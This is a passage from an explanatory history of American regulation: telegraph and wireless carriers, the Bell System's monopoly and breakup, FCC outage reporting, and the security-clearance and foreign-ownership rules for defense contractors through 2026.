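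Equal rights still allowed a company to charge more for a service that cost more to provide, as long as the difference in price was reasonable given the difference in service. The *Call* won its first trial but lost the verdict on appeal because the jury had no evidence of how much the differences in service should have affected the price. It won the second trial, and the Supreme Court upheld that verdict. The case lasted from April 1891 to April 1901. A duty that takes ten years and two trials to enforce is of little use to a small newspaper, which is the practical argument for a commission.

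### Carriers by act of Congress

Congress put interstate telegraph, telephone and cable companies, wired or wireless, under the Interstate Commerce Commission in the Mann-Elkins Act of June 18, 1910. The act declared them common carriers in nearly the same words Congress had used for oil pipelines four years earlier. Their rates had to be just and reasonable, and a customer could now complain to the commission instead of suing. The commission was busy with railroads and did little with this power.

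The new label did not change the result in *Primrose*. The act let companies charge different rates for different classes of message, such as repeated and unrepeated, or press and commercial. In 1921 the Supreme Court held that the limit on liability was part of the lawful rate for an unrepeated message, so it bound even customers who had never agreed to it.

Becoming carriers under the Mann-Elkins Act gave the companies some protection from state law. Michigan had barred telegraph companies from using contracts to avoid liability for negligence, and in *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Commercial Milling Company* (1910) the Supreme Court upheld a milling firm's $960 verdict under that law. The message in that case was sent before the act. By 1919 the Court had held that the act displaced such state rules for interstate messages.

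### Wireless at sea

Congress regulated wireless telegraphy for safety at sea, not because of prices or monopoly. In January 1909 another ship rammed the liner *Republic* in fog off Nantucket, and the *Republic*'s wireless operator called in ships that helped save more than a thousand people. Congress responded with the Wireless Ship Act of June 24, 1910, six days after the Mann-Elkins Act.

From July 1911, an ocean steamer carrying passengers and at least 50 people, including crew, could not leave an American port without a skilled operator and working wireless equipment with a range of at least 100 miles, day or night. Steamers running only between ports less than 200 miles apart were exempt. A captain who broke the rule faced a fine of up to $5,000. The company that installed the equipment also had to exchange messages with ships and stations using rival systems, because a distress call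 is of little use if the nearest ship's operator refuses to answer another company's customers.

The 1910 act did not require ships to keep an operator listening. On the night of April 14, 1912, the *Californian* stopped among ice, probably less than 20 miles from the *Titanic*. Its only operator tried to warn the *Titanic*, whose operator was busy sending passengers' private messages and told him to keep quiet. The *Californian*'s operator switched off his set and went to bed minutes before the *Titanic* struck an iceberg. The only operator on the *Carpathia*, about 58 miles away, happened to still be awake and heard the distress call. The *Carpathia* rescued about 700 people, and about 1,500 died. Whether the *Californian* could have arrived in time remains disputed.

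Congress changed the law that July to require ships to carry at least two operators, with one always on duty, and an independent power supply that could run the wireless for at least four hours. Cargo ships could use a crew member trained to recognize distress calls in place of the second operator. The law still applied only to ships with 50 or more people aboard, but it now covered ships without passengers too. The 1910 rule would not have covered a voyage like the *Californian*'s that night, because the ship had no passengers.

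The Radio Act of August 13, 1912, required federal licenses for stations and operators that sent messages across state lines or to ships. Every station had to give distress calls absolute priority and stop transmitting when it heard one, unless it was helping. Operators could not reveal the contents of private messages. But the act left the government almost no control over who could broadcast. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that the Secretary of Commerce had to license any qualified applicant, even when the new station would interfere with existing ones.

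## The Bell System, 1907 to 1992

The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 made telephone and telegraph companies common carriers. The largest telephone company, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), was already asking for regulation. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which included local telephone companies across the country, the equipment maker Western Electric and, from 1925, the research center Bell Laboratories. AT&T's managers offered to accept public control of its prices in return for public acceptance of its monopoly. The resulting arrangement lasted until 1984.

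### Why AT&T asked for regulation

Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept competitors out until the second expired on January 30, 1894. About 6,000 independent telephone companies started in the following years, mostly in towns that the Bell company had never wired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Western Electric would not sell to them, so new manufacturers appeared, according to the encyclopedia entry *AT&T Corporation*. Bell responded by expanding from 240,000 telephones in 1892 to 800,000 in 1899, but by 1907 it had only about half of the country's telephones.

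Hundreds of towns then had two telephone systems that did not connect. Suppose such a town had 1,000 subscribers. On a single system, they could form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 different pairs of callers. If two companies had 500 subscribers each, they could form only 2 × (500 × 499 ÷ 2) = 249,500. The town paid for two switchboards and two sets of poles but got about half the possible connections. A shop that wanted calls from everyone had to rent two telephones.

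Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, campaigned against this under the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". By universal service he meant that every subscriber could reach every other; the phrase did not yet mean cheap or subsidized telephones. In the annual report for 1907 he told shareholders that competing exchanges wasted money and that he had no serious objection to public control, provided it was independent and fair and allowed capital a fair return. A few years later he went further, writing that regulation by permanent commissions "has come and come to stay" and that effective regulation was inconsistent with effective competition, as quoted in the newspaper article *For Public Control*. He also expected good regulation to end the demand for government ownership, which was then a serious prospect.

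Vail was right that a town needed one network, but one company didn't have to own it. Two companies could connect the same 499,500 pairs of subscribers by joining their wires, much as railroads exchanged freight cars, and many independents wanted to do this. Vail replied that only common control could produce uniform equipment and operating methods.

He also argued that competition had not lowered prices. AT&T's yearly revenue from local service fell from $69.75 per telephone in 1895 to $31.28 in 1910, and AT&T's figures showed similar reductions in cities with and without a second company. But prices had started falling around the time the patents expired, and a second company could still enter a city that had only one. By AT&T's own count, cities with two companies had 10.43 telephones per 100 people in 1909, after adjusting for people who had both, while cities with only Bell had 9.77.

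### The Kingsbury Commitment

Bell bought many of its independent rivals and refused to connect with others. In January 1913 Attorney General George Wickersham passed the independents' complaints to the Interstate Commerce Commission and suggested a full investigation. Later that year the Justice Department sued Bell in Oregon over its conduct in the western states. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was also pressing for federal ownership of the wires. On December 19, 1913, AT&T's vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, sent the new attorney general, James McReynolds, a letter making three promises.

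The first was to sell AT&T's stock in Western Union. AT&T had bought about 30 percent of the company in 1909, and Vail had become president of both. The sale separated the telegraph from the telephone but did not create a competitor in long-distance calls, because Western Union had never become a successful one.

Second, AT&T promised that no Bell company would buy a telephone company that competed with it. AT&T agreed to ask the Justice Department or the Interstate Commerce Commission what to do about purchases it had already begun. It could still buy companies that did not compete with Bell.

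The third promise was to connect independent companies to Bell's long-distance lines. An independent had to build a line to the nearest Bell exchange, and Bell operators controlled the call from there. Its subscribers could call any exchange more than fifty miles away for Bell's regular charge plus ten cents. Calls over AT&T's own interstate long-distance lines had no minimum distance and no extra charge. Bell used its own wires for the whole distance wherever it had them, so the independents gained access to Bell's network but little chance to build a rival one.

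McReynolds accepted the same day. Wilson wrote to him that it was "very gratifying" that the company should volunteer to adjust to "the conditions of competition" (*Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, 1913). The commitment was neither a statute nor a court judgment, and AT&T's main reason to keep it was that the government could still sue.

The Justice Department soon relaxed the second promise. In 1914 it let Bell buy an independent system in a town with two competing networks. From 1917 Bell could buy a competitor if it sold the same number of telephones to independents elsewhere. Bell and the independents traded customers under this rule until each town had only one telephone company. Independents that gained their own territory had reason to be satisfied, but the trades removed the competition that Wilson had welcomed.

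Congress ended the restriction with the Willis-Graham Act of 1921, which let telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. The commission approved 271 of 274 requests between 1921 and 1934. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64 percent in 1921 to 83 percent in 1939, when it also had 98 percent of the long-distance wire.

### A year under the Post Office

The federal government controlled the telephone and telegraph systems from August 1, 1918, to July 31, 1919, as a war measure. Burleson was in charge, but Bell's officers kept running their companies with little interference from Washington. Staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which later took over telephone regulation, collected the documents in *Control of Telephone Communications* (1937).

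Under a contract that AT&T had proposed, the government guaranteed the company's expenses, interest and depreciation, and dividends at their average for 1915 to 1917. Costs rose, and Burleson had to choose between a growing deficit and higher rates. On the advice of company officials, he raised long-distance rates in December 1918 and local rates in March 1919. Bell had been seeking such increases one state at a time.

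Several states challenged the new rates in court. AT&T lent a lawyer to the Post Office to help defend the rates, and the company's general counsel directed the cases. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rates on June 2, 1919. Vail then stepped up a campaign for the return of the wires, and Congress gave them back on August 1. The increases stayed in force for up to four months, unless local regulators changed them sooner. The government ended the year with a deficit of more than $9 million.

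The FCC staff blamed the loss on the contract rather than on official inefficiency. They wrote this while investigating AT&T, so their view that the company "engineered" the return of its lines deserves some caution. The contract terms and the sequence of events are easier to verify, and they show that the government took on the financial risk while the company kept day-to-day control.

### The Communications Act and the rate of return

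Gifford (1927), then AT&T's president, told state regulators in *Speech by Walter S. Gifford* that the telephone business was "from its very nature carried on without competition in the usual sense". By then few regulators would have disagreed. The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and gave it the Interstate Commerce Commission's authority over interstate telephone and telegraph service. Carriers had much the same duties as railroads, including charging reasonable, published rates and getting permission before they built interstate lines or discontinued service.

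Congress added national defense and the safety of life and property to the purposes of the new commission, and the FCC later relied on those words to impose reliability duties. States kept control of local rates. The act did not grant AT&T a monopoly, though its rules on new lines and mergers made one easier to keep.

Regulators controlled Bell's prices by limiting its profit. Under rate-of-return regulation, a commission adds up a company's yearly expenses E, including depreciation and taxes. It then adds a fair return at rate r on the rate base B, which is the money invested in plant and not yet written off. The revenue the company may collect is

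R = E + rB.

Suppose a telephone company has expenses of $300, plant worth $1,000 and an allowed return of 8 percent. It may collect 300 + 0.08 × 1,000 = $380. With ten subscribers, that comes to $38 each.

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that this formula can reward a company for building too much. Suppose investors would accept a 6 percent return, and the company can buy a $100 machine that saves $5 a year in wages. The machine isn't worth buying, because the capital costs $6 a year (ignoring depreciation). But the purchase raises the rate base to $1,100 and cuts expenses to $295, so allowed revenue becomes $295 + $88 = $383. Customers pay $3 more, shareholders earn $2 more than the capital costs, and $1 is wasted.

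The company has an incentive to overbuild only if the allowed return exceeds its cost of capital. If regulators allow 5 percent when investors want 6, the company loses money on every new machine and has reason to build too little. Commissions could also exclude wasteful plant from the rate base. Evidence that utilities overbuilt for this reason is mixed, partly because it can be hard to tell whether equipment was added as a margin of safety or to pad the rate base.

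Bell also had an incentive to inflate equipment prices because it bought from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. If Western Electric charged $120 for a switch worth $100, it made an extra $20, and the local Bell company could then earn its return on $120. The FCC mostly settled Bell's interstate rates by informal negotiation and did not finish a formal review of the company's earnings until 1967, when it allowed a return of 7 to 7.5 percent.

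### Sandia and the 1956 consent decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing manufacturers. It argued that Bell companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, and that this shut out other makers and left regulators with no market price to compare with Western Electric's prices.

That May, President Harry Truman asked AT&T to manage Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque, New Mexico, that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, agreed, but pointed out that the lawsuit sought to break up the same combination of research, manufacturing and operation that had made the government want AT&T. AT&T ran Sandia through a subsidiary from November 1949 until 1993, taking no profit or fee. It therefore had a contractor's duty to keep the government's weapons secrets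 in addition to its duty as a carrier to serve the public.

Western Electric and Bell Laboratories also worked on the Nike antiaircraft missile and on the chain of Arctic radar stations built to detect Soviet bombers. The Defense Department asked for a delay in the lawsuit during the Korean War. In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Attorney General Herbert Brownell urging him to settle it without splitting the company, arguing that a split would disrupt defense projects. Defense work was a real reason for caution, since few other firms could have replaced Bell quickly. But a House subcommittee later found that AT&T had supplied much of the wording of Wilson's letter, and so had helped write the government's assessment of how much the country needed the company. The subcommittee also found that Brownell had privately encouraged an AT&T lawyer to look for concessions the company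 could accept.

The parties settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, the decree confined the Bell companies to regulated communications services and Western Electric to the kinds of equipment those companies used. Both could still work for the government. The restriction addressed the worry that a regulated monopoly could enter other businesses and hide their costs in telephone bills. It also kept AT&T from selling computers commercially, although its laboratories were designing them.

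The second main remedy required Bell to license its existing patents to American companies without royalties, except for a few large firms that already had cross-licensing agreements with it. Bell also had to license future patents at reasonable rates.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured the decree's effect by comparing later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other firms. After the decree, follow-on innovation increased and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. A 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues put the overall increase at 17 percent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

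The difference between industries is the more informative result. A small electronics firm could use a Bell patent to make a product and sell it to anyone, but a firm that used one to make a better telephone switch had few potential customers because the Bell companies bought from Western Electric. The study relies on patents, so it misses unpatented inventions, but its matched comparison makes it harder to attribute the increase to a general boom in electronics.

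### Harm to the network

Bell owned the telephones in its customers' homes. Its tariff, the published schedule of rates and conditions, forbade customers to attach anything the company had not supplied. Bell justified the rule as protection for the network, since faulty equipment could put dangerous voltages on a line and injure a repair worker, or interfere with other people's calls.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. It had no electrical connection to the telephone, but the FCC upheld the ban on it in 1955, reasoning that it impaired the service by making speech harder to understand. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision in 1956. The judges observed that a customer could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that subscribers could use their telephones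 in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

The FCC went further in 1968 in a case about the Carterfone, a cradle that held a telephone handset and passed sound to and from a two-way radio. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold it so that people in the field, such as oil workers, could talk to someone on the telephone network. The FCC found that the device did no harm, and struck down the ban on outside attachments because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. Telephone companies could still keep out equipment that caused damage.

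AT&T responded by letting customers connect other companies' equipment through a protective device that they had to rent from Bell. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1970 that uncontrolled connection could harm the network, but that technical standards with enforced certification could prevent this as well as Bell's device could. The FCC set up a certification program in 1975. Manufacturers had to show that their equipment met limits on voltage and signal power, and customers could then plug it in directly. Equipment still had to be safe for the network, but the FCC, rather than Bell, now decided what was safe.

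Lawrence reports in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that the number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. Lawrence also credits the new policy with the fax machine, the answering machine and the computer modem. Versions of all three existed before 1968, so a safer claim is that the policy let ordinary customers buy and connect them.

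### The breakup

New firms were also entering long-distance service. In 1969 the FCC let MCI offer private microwave links between Chicago and St. Louis, and MCI later moved into ordinary long-distance calls. MCI needed Bell's local lines to reach its customers. In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, alleging that it used its local monopolies to obstruct rivals in both long-distance service and equipment. According to Lawrence, before the breakup Bell had more than 85 percent of local service, 85 percent of long-distance service and 82 percent of the equipment market.

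The Defense Department objected again in 1981, when Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case. He argued that the armed forces depended on a single integrated network and that several companies would find it harder than one to restore service in an emergency. William Baxter, who led the Antitrust Division, refused, and the trial went ahead.

The parties announced a settlement in January 1982 that took effect on January 1, 1984. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional groups. It kept Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and the long-distance network, and was freed from the 1956 limits on its business. The new decree put similar limits on the regional companies, which had inherited the local monopolies. At first they could not manufacture equipment or carry most long-distance calls.

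The settlement addressed the Pentagon's concern by requiring the regional companies to maintain a central organization that gave the government a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The same concern had helped keep the company whole in 1956, but the 1982 negotiators treated it as a coordination problem that separate companies could solve if the decree required them to.

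The local Bell companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 percent in 1986. Lawrence, an official of the division that brought the case, cites research finding that the pace and variety of telecommunications patents increased after the breakup, and that Bell Laboratories produced as many high-quality patents as before. Digital technology was also changing quickly in those years, which makes the effect of the breakup hard to isolate. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes AT&T as having "in key respects, reassembled" through later mergers.

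### Keeping the network running

Bell's reliability had long depended on its own engineering standards and the spending regulators allowed. Federal planners also gave it emergency duties. After the Cuban missile crisis exposed weaknesses in government communications, President John Kennedy created the National Communications System in 1963 to coordinate federal agencies' networks, which relied heavily on AT&T's lines. In 1982, with the breakup approaching, President Ronald Reagan appointed a committee of industry executives to advise on emergency communications. In 1984, a center opened where staff from the government and competing carriers worked together on plans to restore service.

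Ordinary breakdowns led to the next duty. Outages grew more severe from 1988 to 1991. In January 1990 a software fault blocked about half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours. On June 26, 1991, large outages hit both the East and West coasts while Congress was considering a bill to make the FCC enforce reliability standards. A House committee titled its report on the FCC's record *Asleep at the Switch*.

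In 1992 the FCC began requiring telephone carriers to report major outages, according to its *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004). A final report had to identify the root cause and assess whether any known industry practice would have prevented the failure. Carriers and manufacturers used the reports to write more than seven hundred "best practices", such as keeping duplicate power supplies in separate places. The FCC encouraged companies to follow these practices but did not require them to. Carriers filed 219 initial reports in 1996 and 142 in 2002, with a peak of 230 in 1999. The FCC saw a general decline, though the yearly numbers vary too much to prove one.

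By 2004 carriers had to report an outage if it lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect 30,000 customers. That year the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004) extended the duty to wireless and satellite companies. It kept the 30-minute minimum but replaced the customer threshold with 900,000 user-minutes, the number of users an outage could affect multiplied by its length in minutes. The table applies both tests to three invented outages, counting each customer as one user.

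| Users | Minutes | User-minutes | Reportable before 2004 change | Reportable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 30 | 900,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 90 | 900,000 | No | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000,000 | No | No |

The new test covered long failures in smaller places, where people may have no other way to call for help. Staff of the Kansas utility commission wanted a lower threshold of 150,000 user-minutes to capture more rural outages, but the FCC declined. Neither test covered a failure that ended within half an hour, however many people it affected. Some places matter more than their number of users suggests, so the FCC added separate rules for emergency call centers and for 806 of the country's larger airports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an outage could also count as "mission-affecting" if the federal agency running the facility considered the outage critical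 to national security or emergency operations.

Industry groups had proposed voluntary reporting. The Department of Homeland Security said it could accept this if every carrier firmly committed to report fully and on time. The FCC found no evidence that they would, and kept reporting mandatory. In February 2004 the FCC had credited public access to the reports with helping companies learn from one another's failures, but in August it gave way and made them confidential because the same details could help a terrorist choose a target. The FCC shared the reports with Homeland Security and promised to use them in general guidance.

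The FCC's *Extension of the Commission's Rules Regarding Outage Reporting* (2012) extended outage reporting requirements to companies that provide telephone service over the internet. In the June 2026 Code of Federal Regulations, *47 C.F.R. § 4.9* still requires a cable company to notify the FCC within 120 minutes of discovering an outage that has lasted 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes of telephone service.

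## Defense contractors and security clearance, 1940 to 2026

A defense contractor's duties come from its access to secrets, whatever its market share. AT&T owed duties to telephone subscribers because it ran most of the country's telephones, but it owed duties at Sandia because its engineers worked on nuclear weapons. A ten-person machine shop with the same weapons drawings would have owed much the same duties. A company normally accepts these duties by signing a contract, which it is free to refuse. The government has at times wanted to compel firms that refused, and the Supreme Court has limited how far the government can go without Congress.

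### From war plants to secrecy agreements

The first controls dealt with production. The Selective Training and Service Act of September 1940, best known for the draft, let the President place compulsory orders that manufacturers had to fill before private ones. If a company refused, the government could take over its plant in return for fair compensation.

The U.S. Supreme Court, reviewing the history in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), found only sporadic efforts before the Second World War to check who worked in private plants that made military goods. During the war, the War Department ran a formal program to get spies and saboteurs discharged from those plants. In 1946 it began requiring contractors to sign secrecy agreements before they received classified information. Contractors also needed the department's consent before an employee could see anything marked Secret or Top Secret.

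Unlike the wartime program, which protected factories, the secrecy agreements protected information, so they applied to any company that received it, in peace as well as war.

### Secret from creation

A document normally becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. In the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb, all atomic energy information was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment it was created, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. Quist adds that officials gave little thought to principles for releasing any of it until near the end of the war.

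Congress kept these controls in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which Quist describes as the first American statute to set up a program restricting the spread of information. The act moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission. It also created Restricted Data, which covered information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. All such data was secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. On the plain words of the act, a physicist at a private company who worked out a bomb design alone would hold Restricted Data, even without a government contract.

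Congress regulated atomic energy because the capability was dangerous, and it did so before any private firm had it. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress acknowledged that it could not yet determine how civilian atomic energy would change society, and called it a field "in which unknown factors are involved". At first the act affected few private firms because the government owned all the fissionable material. A 1954 act let companies own reactors under license, and the Atomic Energy Commission began issuing permits that gave them access to some Restricted Data.

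The government tried to enforce the rule against an outsider in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge barred publication, but other publications printed similar material within months, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court decided it. Courts still have not settled whether the Constitution allows Congress to make a private person's own ideas secret.

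### The engineer who lost his clearance

William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation in 1937 and became its vice president and general manager. He had designed a rocket launcher that the Navy used for years. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy wrote to the company that Greene's access to Navy secrets was inconsistent with national security, and asked it to keep him away from Navy projects. Greene received no hearing first, although a review board had approved him for Secret work fifteen months earlier.

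The company had promised in a Navy contract to follow the Defense Department's security manual, which required it to exclude anyone the department named. Under the manual, exclusion did not imply dismissal. But Greene, the general manager, could do almost none of his job without access, so the company discharged him. He had earned $18,000 a year. He could not find another job in aeronautics and became an architectural draftsman at $4,700.

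The accusations concerned the years 1942 to 1947, when Greene's wife at the time had friends whom the government suspected of being Communists. He had also visited the Russian Embassy. He said he went to sell his company's products, and company executives supported his account. The government called no witnesses at his hearings. Its boards relied on statements from informants whom Greene could not question and whom the board members had never met.

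The Supreme Court ruled for Greene on a narrow ground. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorized a program that could deprive people of their professions without letting them confront their accusers. The Secretary of Defense and the heads of the armed services had created the program through their own directives. Warren left open whether such a program would be constitutional with that authorization.

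President Dwight Eisenhower supplied the authority in February 1960. The National Archives' *Executive Order 10865* (1960) gives a person facing the loss of a clearance written reasons, time to prepare, and a chance to appear in person with a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. The order also keeps much of what Greene had objected to. An agency can still use a confidential informant's statement if revealing the source would do substantial harm. The applicant then gets a summary of the statement, and only the department head, after personally reviewing the file, can decide against the applicant. The department head can also skip the whole procedure if it would be inconsistent with national security, and that judgment is final.

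In 1988 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a Navy employee, that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside reviewers should not second-guess the reasons for refusing one. Greene's case had given employees a fairer procedure, but the executive branch still decided who got a clearance.

### Getting and keeping a facility clearance

By the 1990s several agencies ran overlapping industrial security rules. In January 1993 President George H. W. Bush merged them into the National Industrial Security Program through *Executive Order 12829* (National Archives, 1993). The order required contractors to protect classified information to the same standard as the executive branch. The Secretary of Defense became the main inspector, while the energy, nuclear and intelligence agencies kept control of their own categories of information. Contractors got seats on an advisory committee, and the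 officials who wrote the program's manual had to weigh the cost of each requirement against the threat and the likely damage from a leak.

The manual, eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), is now a federal regulation. Suppose a forty-person company in Ohio makes a sensor that the Navy wants for a classified submarine project. Its sponsor would be either the Navy's contracting office or a cleared shipbuilder that wants it as a subcontractor. Under the regulation, the sponsor can start the clearance process while the company is still bidding, if the company must see classified information to bid.

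The company then names three officials, all American citizens. The first, whom eCFR's *Procedures* calls the senior management official, is accountable for the facility and can't delegate that accountability. A facility security officer runs day-to-day protection, and a third official runs the insider-threat program, which looks for employees who might leak or steal. Each official needs a personal clearance at the company's level, though in a small company one person may hold more than one of these posts. Major shareholders and others who can influence the business must either get clearances too or accept a formal board resolution that excludes them from classified matters.

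The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles company clearances for the Defense Department, checks the company's record and its foreign ties. It may grant an interim clearance while investigations continue. The company needs separate approval to store classified documents on its premises, and it can't use its clearance in advertising.

From then on the company has to watch its own staff and report on them. Since 2016 the Defense Department has required it to run an insider-threat program that combines security, personnel and computer records. The requirement came three years after Edward Snowden, who worked for the cleared contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave National Security Agency documents to journalists. The company must tell the FBI about possible espionage, sabotage or terrorism at any of its sites. It must tell the Defense Department's security agency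 about attempts to get secrets out of employees, changes in ownership, and unfavorable information on any cleared employee, though not rumors. Courts have protected contractors from defamation suits over reports that the rules require.

If classified information leaks, the company investigates at once and files an initial report. It then files a final report that identifies the person responsible, the steps it has taken to prevent a repeat, and any punishment. After a cyber incident on a classified system, a defense contractor must report immediately, hand over a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and let Defense Department staff examine its equipment to find out what the intruders took.

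Non-citizens are mostly excluded from classified work. The security agency can grant a non-citizen a limited authorization for a specific contract if the person has rare skills and no suitable American is readily available. That authorization never covers Top Secret material, Restricted Data or intelligence.

Government inspectors visit a cleared company periodically, sometimes without notice, and may examine any area or container on the premises. The company also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior official certifies the result in writing. If the security agency finds serious problems, it can invalidate the clearance. The company then can't win new classified contracts, but it can finish existing ones if the customer agrees. If the agency revokes the clearance, the company must stop all classified work.

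How much these penalties hurt a company depends on how much it needs the government's business. The Ohio firm might close, whereas a large manufacturer with mostly commercial customers would lose one line of work. The Defense Department can also shut out a supplier for reasons other than careless handling of secrets, as it did in 2026 when it excluded Anthropic from its systems.

### A foreign investor

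Under the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a cleared company is considered to have FOCI when a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. The regulation sets no ownership percentage as a threshold. Officials weigh the size of the stake together with how sensitive the information is, whether a foreign government owns any of the investor, and the record of espionage against the United States.

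Suppose a Danish manufacturer wants to invest in the Ohio company. The table takes two examples from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, one with a 10 percent shareholder and one with a 25 percent shareholder, and adds a takeover.

| Danish stake | Remedy | What the investor keeps | Limit on the secrets the company may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, no board seat | Board resolution | Shares, but no role in classified work | None |
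| 25%, with a board seat | Security control agreement | Its seat, alongside at least one cleared outside director | None |
| 60% | Special security agreement | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business | Most sensitive categories may need a special finding |
| 60% | Proxy agreement | Profits and a veto over a few major decisions | None |

When a foreign investor owns 10 percent of a defense contractor, the contractor's board certifies that the investor will not have access to secrets and can't hold a post that would influence classified work. At 25 percent, the investor can sit on the board, so the contractor needs an outside director who is an American with a clearance and no earlier connection to either firm.

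The takeover is harder. The Ohio company must notify the security agency when negotiations begin and propose a way to neutralize the foreign control. Under a special security agreement, the smallest allowed board has three cleared outside directors, one cleared company officer and one representative of the Danish owner, so the owner has one vote in five despite holding 60 percent of the shares. If the sensor work involves Top Secret information, officials may also have to determine that giving it to a foreign-owned company serves the national interest. If the work involves Restricted Data, the Energy Department must agree, and it has 30 days to answer.

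A proxy agreement avoids that finding because it takes the owner out of management. Three cleared Americans vote the Danish shares, though the owner must still consent to a merger, a bankruptcy filing, the sale of most of the assets and similar steps. The Danish company therefore has to choose between a say in running the business and unrestricted access to classified work, and a buyer that wanted the firm for its technology may get little from either agreement. Both agreements expire after five years.

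Foreign influence without ownership calls for different remedies. If the Ohio company owed a large debt to a foreign bank, for instance, officials might ask it to refinance.

### Sensitive but not secret

Many more companies handle military information that is sensitive but unclassified, such as technical drawings for ordinary parts. The government calls this controlled unclassified information. Facility clearance doesn't cover it, so the Defense Department protects it through contract clauses and 110 cybersecurity requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

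For years contractors mostly vouched for their own cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which dates from 2019, was supposed to check them. Level 1 covers basic contract information. According to SecurityWeek, Level 2 applies the 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds 24 more and requires a government assessment every three years. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, began the first phase on November 10, 2025, relying mainly on self-assessments (U.S. Department of War, 2025). In the second phase, from November 10, 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have needed an outside assessor.

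The Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements in July 2026. Government research had suggested that the phase would drive many businesses out of defense work, and officials put the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Self-assessments continue, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). The Defense Department then asked for comments and received 997 responses, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*.

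The suspension removed the outside check on the 110 requirements, which still apply. That check would have been imperfect, because each contractor would have hired its own assessor, as steamboat owners paid their boiler inspectors under the 1838 act. Still, a company grading its own security has more reason to be generous than an assessor it hires, even though a knowingly false score can bring a fraud suit for triple damages.

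The department moved toward tighter rules on foreign ownership. Covington's *Proposed rule issued to implement expanded FOCI disclosure and risk mitigation requirements* (2026) describes a rule the department proposed on May 7, 2026. It would require many firms with unclassified contracts to disclose their ultimate owners and, if necessary, accept remedies like those in the Danish example. The 2019 statute behind the rule covers contracts worth more than $5 million. Venable's *Foreign owned defense firms take note new rule* (2026) quotes the department as saying that foreign adversaries had exploited the lack of such checks to reach sensitive information and technology. ExecutiveGov reports that the law firm Wiley estimates the rule could affect as many as 37,740 contractors and subcontractors.

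Both decisions concern firms that may never handle classified material. A wider threshold protects more information, but each added requirement gives small suppliers, for whom the Pentagon may be a minor customer, another reason to sell elsewhere.

### Who answers for accidents

Inspectors who review a cleared company check its safes, computers and staff, but not whether its product might accidentally kill someone. Other parts of the contract set safety duties, which are narrower than the security requirements.

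Explosives have the strictest rules, which grew out of an accident. In July 1926 lightning set off a Navy ammunition depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey, and the explosions killed about twenty people. Two years later Congress had the Army and Navy form a joint board on explosives safety. Companies that make or store munitions for the Defense Department now follow a safety manual that keeps explosives a minimum distance from people. For quantities between about 30,000 and 100,000 pounds of the most dangerous class, the distance in feet to the nearest inhabited building is

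d = 40 × ∛W,

where W is the weight in pounds. A store of 64,000 pounds must therefore stand 40 × 40 = 1,600 feet from the nearest house.

System safety, a method for finding hazards while engineers are still designing a weapon, developed after accidents in missile silos in the early 1960s. The military standard for system safety, first issued in 1969, applies when a contract includes it. Engineers rate each hazard by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. A fault that could kill someone and will probably occur sometime in the equipment's life counts as high risk. The contractor must try to remove the fault through design or guard against it, but a senior official can accept the remaining risk on the government's behalf, because the government may want an aircraft even if it is dangerous.

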